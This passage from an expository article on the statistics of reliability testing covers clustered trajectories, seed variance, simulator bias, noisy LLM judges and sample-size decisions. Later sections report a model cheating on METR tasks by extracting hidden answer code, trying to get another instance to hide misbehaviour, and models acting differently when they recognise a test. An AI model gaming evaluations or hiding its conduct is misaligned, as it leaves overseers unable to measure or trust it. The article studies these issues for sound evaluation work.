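The standard error rises from 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points, and the textbook interval widens from 86.6–93.4% to 81.1–98.9%. This interval is still too narrow, because the engineer has only ten mazes to estimate how much mazes differ. Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26, which widens the interval to about 80–100%.

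More runs in the same mazes hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches g/r, which is 10/0.2 = 50.

| Mazes | Trajectories per maze | Total | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 44 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 49 | 4.3 |
| 10 | no limit | no limit | 50 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 107 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 214 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.7 |

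A convergence plot of runs in the same ten mazes settles at the robot's average success rate in those ten. That average typically differs by 4.2 percentage points from the success rate over all the mazes the engineer could have drawn, and the plot doesn't show this difference.

The engineer can get the correct standard error without estimating r. If every maze has the same number of trajectories, they can divide the standard deviation of the ten mazes' success rates by √10. In the example, the standard deviation is about 14 points, which again gives a standard error of 4.5 points. For a resampling band, they should draw whole mazes rather than single trajectories.

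Grouping also weakens the evidence from a sample without failures. If 300 independent trajectories contain no crash, the crash probability is at most about 1%. But suppose the robot is safe in ordinary mazes and nearly always crashes in those with a glass wall. Each maze then counts as one observation, however often the robot drives through it. After ten mazes without a crash, up to 26% of all mazes could still have a glass wall, according to the earlier table for samples without failures.

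### Which claim the sample has to support

The 300 trajectories give as much information as 44 independent ones for a claim about new mazes. If the claim is only about the robot's success rate in these ten mazes, differences between mazes cause no error, because no other maze could have been in the sample. The standard error then depends only on the variation between runs in the same maze, and is √(0.8 × 0.09/300), or 1.5 points. An ordinary interval for 300 independent trajectories is slightly wider than necessary in this case.

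A claim about new mazes needs many mazes, drawn at random from the same source as the future ones. (Mazes unlike anything from that source are a separate problem.)

A claim about the training method needs several trained policies. Training the same network with a different random seed changes its initial weights and the random choices made during training, so it produces a different policy with a different success rate. If these rates average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 5 points, and we ignore the mazes, the intraclass correlation between trajectories of the same policy is only about 0.03. But because all 300 trajectories come from one policy, they provide only about as much information as 32 independent ones. The standard error is 5.3 points, and more runs of that policy cannot reduce it below 5. Training five policies and running each 60 times reduces it to 2.8 points.

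A general conclusion about how training affects the robot's dependability therefore requires more than one network per training method, no matter how many trajectories each network produces.

### Variation between training seeds

Reinforcement learning results can depend on the random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups' averages (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) pointed out that every paper reviewed in the 2017 study had used five seeds or fewer.

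*Let's Play Again* (2019) distinguished variation between training runs from variation between games played by a single trained agent, and described the latter as apparently unstudied until then. In *Simplifying Deep Reinforcement Learning via Self-Supervision* (2021), a method performed consistently with at least 80 of 100 training seeds. If one in five training runs goes badly, there is a 33% chance that a sample of five seeds will include no bad run.

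The problem remains in recent work. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments. Averaged over the tasks, the width of its interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. A flat convergence plot can mislead in the same way, but there the samples are trajectories instead of trained policies. *CRAX* considers seeds beyond the fifth of little use on most tasks, but it reports results with ten. Even with ten, the interval is still about 30% wide on the hardest tasks.

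The number of seeds for comparing two training methods follows from a formula much like the earlier ones. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the difference that the researcher wants to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

seeds per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, measured a σ of about 5 points. At that σ, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99. The paper notes that many published improvements are about 2 points and that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

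### Grouped questions in language-model tests

Many tests of language models contain groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats the groups in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary population and calculates clustered standard errors. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of scores in the same group, the product of their deviations from the mean. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

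The paper compares the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each text, and MGSM contains each mathematics question in ten languages. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Effective sample size |
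|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise estimate of how well a model would answer questions about new texts.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

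### Repeated runs of agents

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the intraclass correlation r for agents by running most of them 64 times on each question. On GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, r ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents, r ranged from about 0.50 to 0.74. These values are well above the 0.2 in the maze example.

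GPT-5 with web search answered correctly in 77.3% of its 3,200 trials on 50 FRAMES questions. With r = 0.496, these trials are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and unlimited trials on the same questions would be equivalent to only 101. Mustahsan and colleagues print a standard error formula that treats every trial as independent, which would give a margin of about ±1.5 points. Their results table gives ±8.5 points, which correctly reflects the 50 questions.

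They also derive how best to divide a fixed number of trials among questions. Variance between runs of the same question adds the same amount to the squared standard error however the trials are divided, but variance between questions adds less as the number of questions grows. It is therefore best to use every available question before repeating any. In their example of 400 trials, 100 questions with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 trials each. This assumes that the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs (r = 0.83), a higher r than any they measured. With r = 0.2, the reduction is still 57%.

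The recommendation to trust an improvement in accuracy only if r also rises is harder to accept. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has an accuracy of 50% and an r of 1. A second agent that solves every task 90% of the time is better, yet its r is 0. A high r means that repeating a task is likely to give the same result, which is a reason to add tasks, but it doesn't make a score more accurate.

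Estimates of r from few trials can also be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, the estimate was 0.428 with two trials per question and 0.304 with 64. One cause is that Mustahsan and colleagues measure the variance between questions as the variance of their average scores, which still includes some noise from individual runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) corrects for this noise. It measures r between configurations of an agent, and subtracts each task's average score before pooling tasks, since differences in difficulty would otherwise look like differences between configurations.

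The largest of these studies is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It tested coding agents on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, varying the model, the program that gives it tools, and the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks its next word. It ran each configuration ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs still differed at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. In one case, two such runs matched for 93 tokens and then diverged, and only one of them solved the task.

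At the median standard deviation between runs, 1.5 points, the formula for seeds requires 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues report the same numbers. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so these runs support a claim about those tasks.

Their results also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt. If every task had the same chance of success, the agent would solve a task in all five attempts 0.5% of the time, but it actually did so 15.5% of the time. These scores imply an r of about 0.5. Ten runs therefore reduce the standard error for these 500 tasks to 0.5 points, but the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is still 1.6 points.

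Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes part of this error, because both agents tend to fail on the hard ones. If their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.8 (an assumed value) and each agent has an r of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their success rates on new tasks cannot fall below about 1 point with these 500 tasks. A 1-point improvement might then be well established for SWE-bench Verified but still doubtful for other software.

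When a sample has very few tasks, a single task can decide the comparison. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by an average of 0.054 on a group of five tasks. Its advantage on one of those tasks was 0.300, which added 0.060 to the average, more than the whole lead. The comparison was then rerun three times per configuration, and the three scores for each task were combined into one. This left five paired observations, the correct number for a claim about similar tasks.

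Running a single task many times can still be useful, because scores can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each of its pairings 52 times on one programming task. This design measures consistency on that task precisely, but it provides a sample of only one task for claims about other tasks.

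### The longest tasks in METR's suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes making six independent runs per task and fitting a curve to success against human completion time.

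The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, but few of them are long. According to METR (2026), 31 take humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The news site The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

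Repeating the long tasks would not have solved the problem. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half of the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation r between runs of the same task is about 2/3. With that correlation, six runs on each of five tasks give an effective sample size of about 6.9 independent runs, and the standard error near a success rate of one half is 19 percentage points. A seventh run on each task raises the effective sample size to 7.0, and unlimited runs raise it to 7.5. Adding a sixth task with six runs instead raises it to 8.3.

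The many short tasks help little in measuring strong models. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, which is almost no evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for this length, called the model's horizon, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

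Results from shorter tasks can help estimate the horizon, but only if the fitted curve's assumed shape is correct. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Five tasks are too few to check the curve's shape above 16 hours.

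METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks because METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks, then runs. They suit claims about new tasks but are too wide for comparisons on the same tasks. When METR moved its tests to new software, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 changed from 94 minutes (interval 49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). The intervals mostly overlap, yet the scores differed significantly in a paired test that compared them task by task.

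Adding more long tasks did narrow the intervals. The previous suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. With 31 such tasks, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements again with tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

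## When more trajectories converge on the wrong value

An engineer who records one trajectory in each of 300 randomly chosen mazes avoids the problem of grouped data. But if the mazes exist only in a simulator, the estimate can still converge to a wrong value, because the simulated robot may succeed more often than the real one. Step (3) of the argument for 300 trajectories fails here because the value an estimate converges to need not be the system's true dependability.

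In the underwater robot study, Dong and colleagues estimated the robot's reliability in two ways. One method followed a single trajectory from each start. The other used the regions of reachable states described earlier, and counted a start as unsafe if its region touched the docking cage. Both estimates levelled off, but at different values. At most one of these values can be the true reliability, and the levelling off does not show which, if either, is correct.

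### How bias and sampling error add up

Squaring the sum of the sampling error and the bias, and averaging over many repetitions, gives

average squared error = sampling variance + bias²

Here the sampling variance is the square of the standard error. The product of the two errors averages to zero because the sampling error does.

Suppose a simulated robot succeeds in 93% of its missions and the real one in 90%. The table gives the typical errors, in percentage points, and the chance that a standard 95% confidence interval from simulated trajectories contains the real success rate.

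| Simulated trajectories | Typical sampling error | Typical total error | Chance that the interval contains 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 71% |
| 300 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 | practically zero |

With 300 trajectories, either method's interval contains the real rate in roughly half of all samples (about 62% for the wider Clopper–Pearson interval). With 10,000 trajectories, both intervals are narrow and almost always exclude the real rate.

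The bias is the larger of the two errors from 73 trajectories onwards. Even unlimited simulation leaves an error of 3 points, the same as the typical error from 100 real trajectories. An engineer who can run 100 real missions therefore gains no accuracy by replacing them with a million simulated ones.

Batches, resampling and confidence sequences cannot detect this bias, because they only compare simulated trajectories with each other. Detecting it takes information from outside the sample, and what kind depends on the cause. Earlier sections described two causes: a fitted chain that ignores the order of events, and an importance sampler that almost never produces one kind of failure. The bias can also come from the simulator, the choice of test conditions, the length of the runs, the scoring or the system's reaction to being tested.

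### An inaccurate simulator

A simulator can get friction, lighting, sensor noise or the behaviour of other people slightly wrong, and a small error at each step can change how a mission ends. The direct test is to run the same policy in the same situations in the simulator and in the real world, then compare the scores.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* did this for a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and puts them on a plate or in a box. The robot got partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp. The study tested π₀, a general-purpose robot model, and a policy trained only on a tomato. Each real object was rebuilt in simulation from a photograph. The table gives average scores for 60 paired trials, and the margins in the last column follow from the published variances.

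| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Correlation | Real minus simulated, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.058 ± 0.059 |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.005 ± 0.076 |
| π₀, three starting positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.051 ± 0.043 |

The simulator's predictions were too pessimistic in the third case and probably in the first. In the second case, the averages almost agree, but with 60 pairs the true gap could still be 7 or 8 points in either direction.

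Other simulators are too optimistic. *DreamFAR* (2026) presents a learned simulator and compares it with a real robot on three tasks, such as folding a T-shirt. People scored 32 simulated and 32 real episodes for every combination of policy and task. Progress scores tended to be higher in the simulator than on the real robot. In one episode, the simulated robot reached every stage of the folding 5 to 10 seconds early.

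*DreamFAR* also reports a correlation of 0.71 between simulated and real averages. A correlation can support a ranking of policies, but it does not measure bias, because adding 10 points to every simulated score would not change it. The reported correlation is based on only six pairs of averages, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97.

Measuring a small gap takes many real trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 93% and 90%, an engineer with unlimited simulation needs about 780 real trajectories. Pairing real trials with simulated ones can reduce this to about 250 if the real robot fails in every situation where the simulated one does. If simulated and real failures are unrelated, pairing makes the comparison worse.

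### Test conditions unlike the real ones

Even a perfect simulator gives a biased estimate if the engineer runs it in the wrong mix of situations. Suppose a robot succeeds in 97% of missions in empty corridors and in 70% of missions among people. If 90% of the test missions take place in empty corridors, the estimated success rate converges on 94.3%. In a building where only 60% of missions take place in empty corridors, the robot actually succeeds 86.2% of the time.

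An engineer who knows the real mix can correct the estimate by weighting the two success rates 60:40. With 270 corridor missions and 30 among people, the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.4 points, mostly because so few missions were among people. Sampling 180 corridor missions and 120 among people would reduce the error to 1.8 points. The correction assumes that the robot does as well among people in the new building as it did among people in the test.

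The underwater study divides the starting states into small regions and weights each region's failure rate by how often the robot is expected to start there. But in its experiment, the weights came from the tests' own random starting points, which may differ from those in real use. For safety, the team also ran the real robot only from starts already verified as safe, so those runs could not be used to measure how often other starts lead to a crash.

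A new environment can also change the behaviour within each situation, and then no weighting of old results will be right. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) check for this with new data in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. Their method starts from an interval model that gives a range for the probability of each possible sensor reading in each state. The engineer then records trajectories in the new environment and calculates, for each state, how likely it is that the new probabilities lie within the old ranges.

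Suppose a camera located an obstacle correctly in 170 of 200 old images. The 95% range for its accuracy is about 79% to 90%. If the camera is right in 84 of 100 new images, a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives a chance of about 80% that the new accuracy is in that range. If it is right in only 70, the chance is about 1%, and the engineer should not rely on the old result.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that steers towards a target. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, and the model gave a lower bound of 58% on the probability of success. Four new samples from that environment gave 65% to 78% confidence that the model still applied. In ten environments with a constant error added to the agent's readings, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero each time.

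These were easy cases, since ten ordinary runs would almost certainly have revealed a fall from 100% to 50%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not clearly label those environments as inside or outside the model. Their theorem uses the confidence for the worst state, whereas their experiments report the median over all states. A system could therefore get a high score even if its camera fails in the few states near an obstacle. Peper and colleagues chose the median because some states had too few new observations for a meaningful result, but those states may matter most.

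### Runs that end too early

Many tests stop each run after a fixed number of steps. If a robot has a 1% chance of crashing in each minute, about 98% of two-minute runs but only about 90% of ten-minute missions finish without a crash. Sampling more two-minute runs brings the estimate closer to 98%, even if the real mission lasts ten minutes.

A time limit also leaves some runs without an outcome. Suppose that, of 300 missions, 255 reach the goal, 15 crash and 30 are still under way at the limit. Counting the unfinished missions as failures gives a success rate of 85%. Leaving them out gives 94.4%, and counting them as successes gives 95%. Peper and colleagues count any run that exceeds 100 steps as a failure, which is right if a late arrival is of no use.

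If lateness doesn't matter, the success rate in this sample is between 85% and 95%. Leaving out the unfinished missions assumes that they would end like the others, which is doubtful because a robot still driving at the time limit may be stuck. The best test is to let those 30 missions continue. If they can't be resumed, the engineer can repeat part of the test with twice the time limit and see whether the success rate changes.

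### A judge that makes mistakes

Somebody or something has to decide whether each trajectory violates a rule. For language models, the judge is often another language model. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of clean trajectories that it passes. If the true violation rate is θ, the judge reports a rate of

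p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If 1% of trajectories contain a violation, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate (q₀ = 98%) correctly flags 0.9% of all trajectories and wrongly flags 1.98%. As the judge evaluates more trajectories, the reported rate converges on about 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. More than two thirds of the flagged trajectories contain no violation.

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

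θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here it gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.01, the true rate. In practice, q₀ and q₁ are estimates from trajectories that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore adds a confidence interval that allows for this, and a way to divide the labelling effort between violations and clean cases. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the corrected rate varies in large samples. With n judged trajectories, m₀ labelled clean ones and m₁ labelled violations, its standard error is approximately

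√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With 10,000 judged trajectories, 500 labelled clean ones and 100 labelled violations, the standard error is 0.73 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from below zero to 2.4%. Judging more trajectories could not reduce the standard error below 0.71 points, because nearly all of it comes from estimating the false-alarm rate from the 500 clean cases.

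For such a rare violation, the judge is hardly worth using this way. Having people label 600 randomly drawn trajectories, without the judge, would give a standard error of 0.41 points. A third method, PPI++, starts from those 600 human labels and uses the judge's verdicts on the other trajectories only to reduce the sampling error. In this example, it lowers the standard error to about 0.35 points.

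According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), evaluators can reuse the Rogan–Gladen correction's labels for other models if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them, whereas PPI++ requires labels for each model's own responses. But if the judge's false-alarm rate is 3% for a new model and the evaluator still assumes 2%, the correction gives an estimate of 2.1% when the true rate is 1%. According to the same paper, the correction also becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, which means the judge does little better than guessing.

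*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction on a large scale. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With 3 false alarms in 94 pairs, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the study calculates its intervals by redrawing both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times. The intervals still assume that the error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

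### Three scores for the same runs

Sometimes every label is accurate and the scoring rule is still in dispute. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules:

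| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the rule has such a large effect. A model attempts a long task ten times, solving it properly twice, failing three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. More attempts would make each percentage more precise but wouldn't bring the three closer together.

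Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing result by whatever means. Excluding the cheating attempts would measure honest ability if the model cheated at random, but it probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard. Excluding them also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

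METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The interval from 5 to 40 hours covers the uncertainty under one rule, but another rule gives 71 hours, which is outside that interval. All three numbers also depend on detecting cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as an honest success. METR adds that the instructions given to a model can affect how often it cheats. An evaluator can at least choose the rule before the first run and publish the results under the alternatives, as METR did.

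### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it detects as tests. If it detects 80% of the tests, the measured rate converges on 0.2 × 5% = 1%. After 10,000 test runs, the 95% interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%, while users encounter a rate of 5%.

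Evaluators can look for this by reading the model's written reasoning and separating out the runs that mention a test. In the example, if the model mentions a test whenever it recognises one, the other 2,000 runs contain 100 violations, and the evaluator finds the true rate of 5%. If it mentions only half of the tests it recognises, those 100 violations are spread over 6,000 runs, and the measured rate is 1.7%. The comparison can also mislead if the model recognises some kinds of task more easily than others. A better method is to give the model two versions of the same task, one with the signs of an artificial test removed.

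METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". Its report gives no rate, so it does not show how much this awareness changed any result. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less often in tests, because they may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's incident reports already included attempts by the model to get another instance to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

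Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Training models on whether their reasoning looks acceptable could teach them to hide their intentions, so METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids doing this. Tests built from real conversations, like OpenAI's deployment simulations, probably give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, though they can still differ from real use.

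### Combining real and simulated trials

When the bias comes from a simulator, a few real trials can correct many simulated ones. The engineer runs n situations both in reality and in simulation, and k further situations only in simulation. The estimate is then

average real score + β × (average simulated score in the k extra runs − average simulated score in the n paired runs)

If all the situations come from the same source, the difference between the two simulated averages is zero on average, however wrong the simulator is, so the estimate equals the real score on average. The difference shows whether the n situations happened to be easier or harder than usual, and β sets how strongly the engineer corrects for that. Statisticians call the simulated score a control variate. Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method, with β = 1 in its basic form.

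With unlimited extra simulation, the remaining variance is the variance of (real score − β × simulated score), divided by n. Let s be the standard deviation of the real scores, t that of the simulated ones and ρ their correlation. Then

variance = (s² − 2βρst + β²t²)/n

This variance is smallest at β = ρs/t, where it equals (1 − ρ²)s²/n. With only k extra runs, the factor 1 − ρ² becomes 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n). If the success rate is 90%, 100 real trajectories give a standard error of 3 percentage points. A simulator with a correlation of 0.6 reduces it to 2.4, the same as recording 156 real trajectories. A correlation of 0.07 leaves the standard error almost unchanged.

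Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report examples near both extremes in *Sim2Val*. For self-driving cars at intersections, they estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle from 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated reconstruction of the same scene. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and adding 781 simulations made the estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%.

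Luo and colleagues then trained a small network on 50 of the robot's 200 pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would now give as precise an estimate as 200 real trials, but this excludes the 50 pairs used for training. Over all 200 pairs, the variance fell by only 6%. The approach helps more when the training data come from elsewhere, as in their driving-simulator experiments, where the network was trained on recordings of other kinds of traffic scene.

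The robot-arm study uses prediction-powered inference and calculates its intervals with the betting method behind confidence sequences, so their coverage doesn't depend on a normal approximation. For the tomato policy, 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations gave a 90% interval 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. According to the study, matching the narrower interval without simulation would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot. For π₀ with four starting positions, the saving was over 20%. With three positions, simulation did not help. The correlation between real and simulated scores was close to zero, and their difference varied twice as much as the real scores.

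These savings are smaller than the variance formula suggests. For the tomato policy, the difference between the two scores has about half the variance of the real score, which would halve the number of real trials needed in large samples. The method gives up part of this saving so that its guarantee holds in small samples. The study also tested the control-variate intervals of Luo and colleagues, using one version of a simulator in place of reality, and found signs that their coverage can fall as simulated runs are added.

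With 60 pairs, the intervals for π₀ stopped narrowing within 5,000 extra simulations, although the study reused objects to run up to 50,000. The 60 pairs determine how precisely the engineer knows the simulator's error, and only more real trials can improve that precision.

The method also requires the paired and extra situations to come from the same source, which is hard to arrange. In the robot-arm study, the paired trials used about 120 real objects, while the extra simulations used 3D models from an online collection. For π₀ with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the real objects and 0.772 on the downloaded ones. The combined estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the robot scored 0.825 in reality. The difference may be partly chance, but if the downloaded objects are harder, the estimate is again a biased measure of performance on objects like the real ones.

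Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for cars, because companies prefer to record interesting or dangerous scenes. Their method also estimates only averages, so it is little help in assessing the rare missions that end badly. *X4Val* (2026) removes the need for pairs by training a neural network on data from several sources and using its predictions as the control variate. This makes more existing recordings usable, but anchoring the estimate still requires real trials from the intended conditions.

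## Judging whether a sample is enough for a decision

A robot crashes once in 300 trajectories. This is ample evidence that it completes more than 95% of its missions safely, because a robot with a 5% crash probability would crash at most once in only about 1 in 290,000 such samples. It is poor evidence that the robot completes more than 99% safely, because a robot with a 1% crash probability would crash at most once in 20% of such samples. A hobbyist whose robot crosses an empty room might accept that risk, but a hospital probably wouldn't. Whether 300 trajectories are enough therefore depends on the decision, the threshold at which it would change, and the consequences of a mistake in each direction.

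### One crash in 300 trajectories, judged four ways

If the crash came at trajectory 40, the estimated safety is 99.5% after 200 trajectories and 99.7% after 300. On a plot with an axis from 0 to 1, the curve looks settled, so an engineer who judges by eye would stop. The main advantage of judging by eye is that it takes no extra work and applies to any property without a formula. It may be enough for deciding whether to keep working on a policy, if an error of a few percentage points wouldn't change the decision. But the curve looks equally settled whether the required safety is 95%, 99% or 99.9%.

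An engineer who wants an exact 95% interval at most 2 points wide would also stop, since the interval for safety runs from 98.2% to 99.99%. A fixed width makes sense when the engineer doesn't know who will use the result, because each reader can compare the interval with their own threshold. If the threshold is known, the width is a poor guide to how many trajectories are needed. For a requirement of 90%, a plan of 46 trajectories with at most one crash would have been enough. A requirement of 99% lies inside the interval, so this sample doesn't show whether it is met.

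The verdict is reversed under a test of 99% safety at 95% confidence, which the robot fails because of the 20% figure above. A regulator has good reason to prefer this criterion, since it limits how often unsafe robots pass and doesn't depend on anyone's prior beliefs or cost estimates. But it doesn't account for the cost of a trajectory or the number of missions the robot will run.

The expected value of further sampling includes both. Suppose a company plans 10,000 missions with a robot. Each mission saves $10 in labour and each crash costs $1,000, so the robot is worth using if its crash probability is below 1%. With a uniform prior, one crash in 300 trajectories gives an expected crash probability of 2/302, or 0.66%, so the expected gain from using the robot is about $34,000. There is still a 20% chance that the true crash probability is above 1%.

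More trajectories are worth sampling only if they could change the decision. If at least five of another 300 ended in a crash, the company would give up on the robot, because the expected crash probability would then be at least 7/602, or 1.2%. The chance of this is 11%. On average, the extra trajectories would save the company about $4,000. Knowing the crash probability exactly would save about $8,000, so no sample, however large, can be worth more than that.

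At $5 per trajectory, the 300 extra trajectories cost $1,500 and are a good investment. At $50, they cost $15,000, and the company should decide without them. If it planned only 100 missions, even perfect knowledge would be worth just $80.

The company might therefore use a robot that fails the 99% test, because it weighs both kinds of mistake in dollars, whereas the test keeps wrong approvals below 5% whatever those mistakes cost. The company's calculation leaves out any part of a crash's cost that bystanders bear, and a different prior would change the result. Reijsbergen and colleagues mention a test that works like the company's calculation: the user states the cost of a sample relative to the cost of accepting a false hypothesis, and the test minimises the expected total. In 2014, no major model checker included it.

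### Test plans that allow crashes

The smallest plan for 99% safety at 95% confidence is 299 trajectories without a crash. An engineer can allow for some crashes by recording more trajectories. If the plan allows c crashes, the number of trajectories n has to satisfy

sum over k from 0 to c of (n choose k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(n − k) ≤ 0.05

The left-hand side is the chance that a robot with a crash probability of 1% has at most c crashes. For each c, the table gives the smallest n and the chance that a better robot passes.

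| Crashes allowed | Trajectories | Passes if it crashes in 0.5% of missions | Passes if it crashes in 0.2% of missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | 96% |

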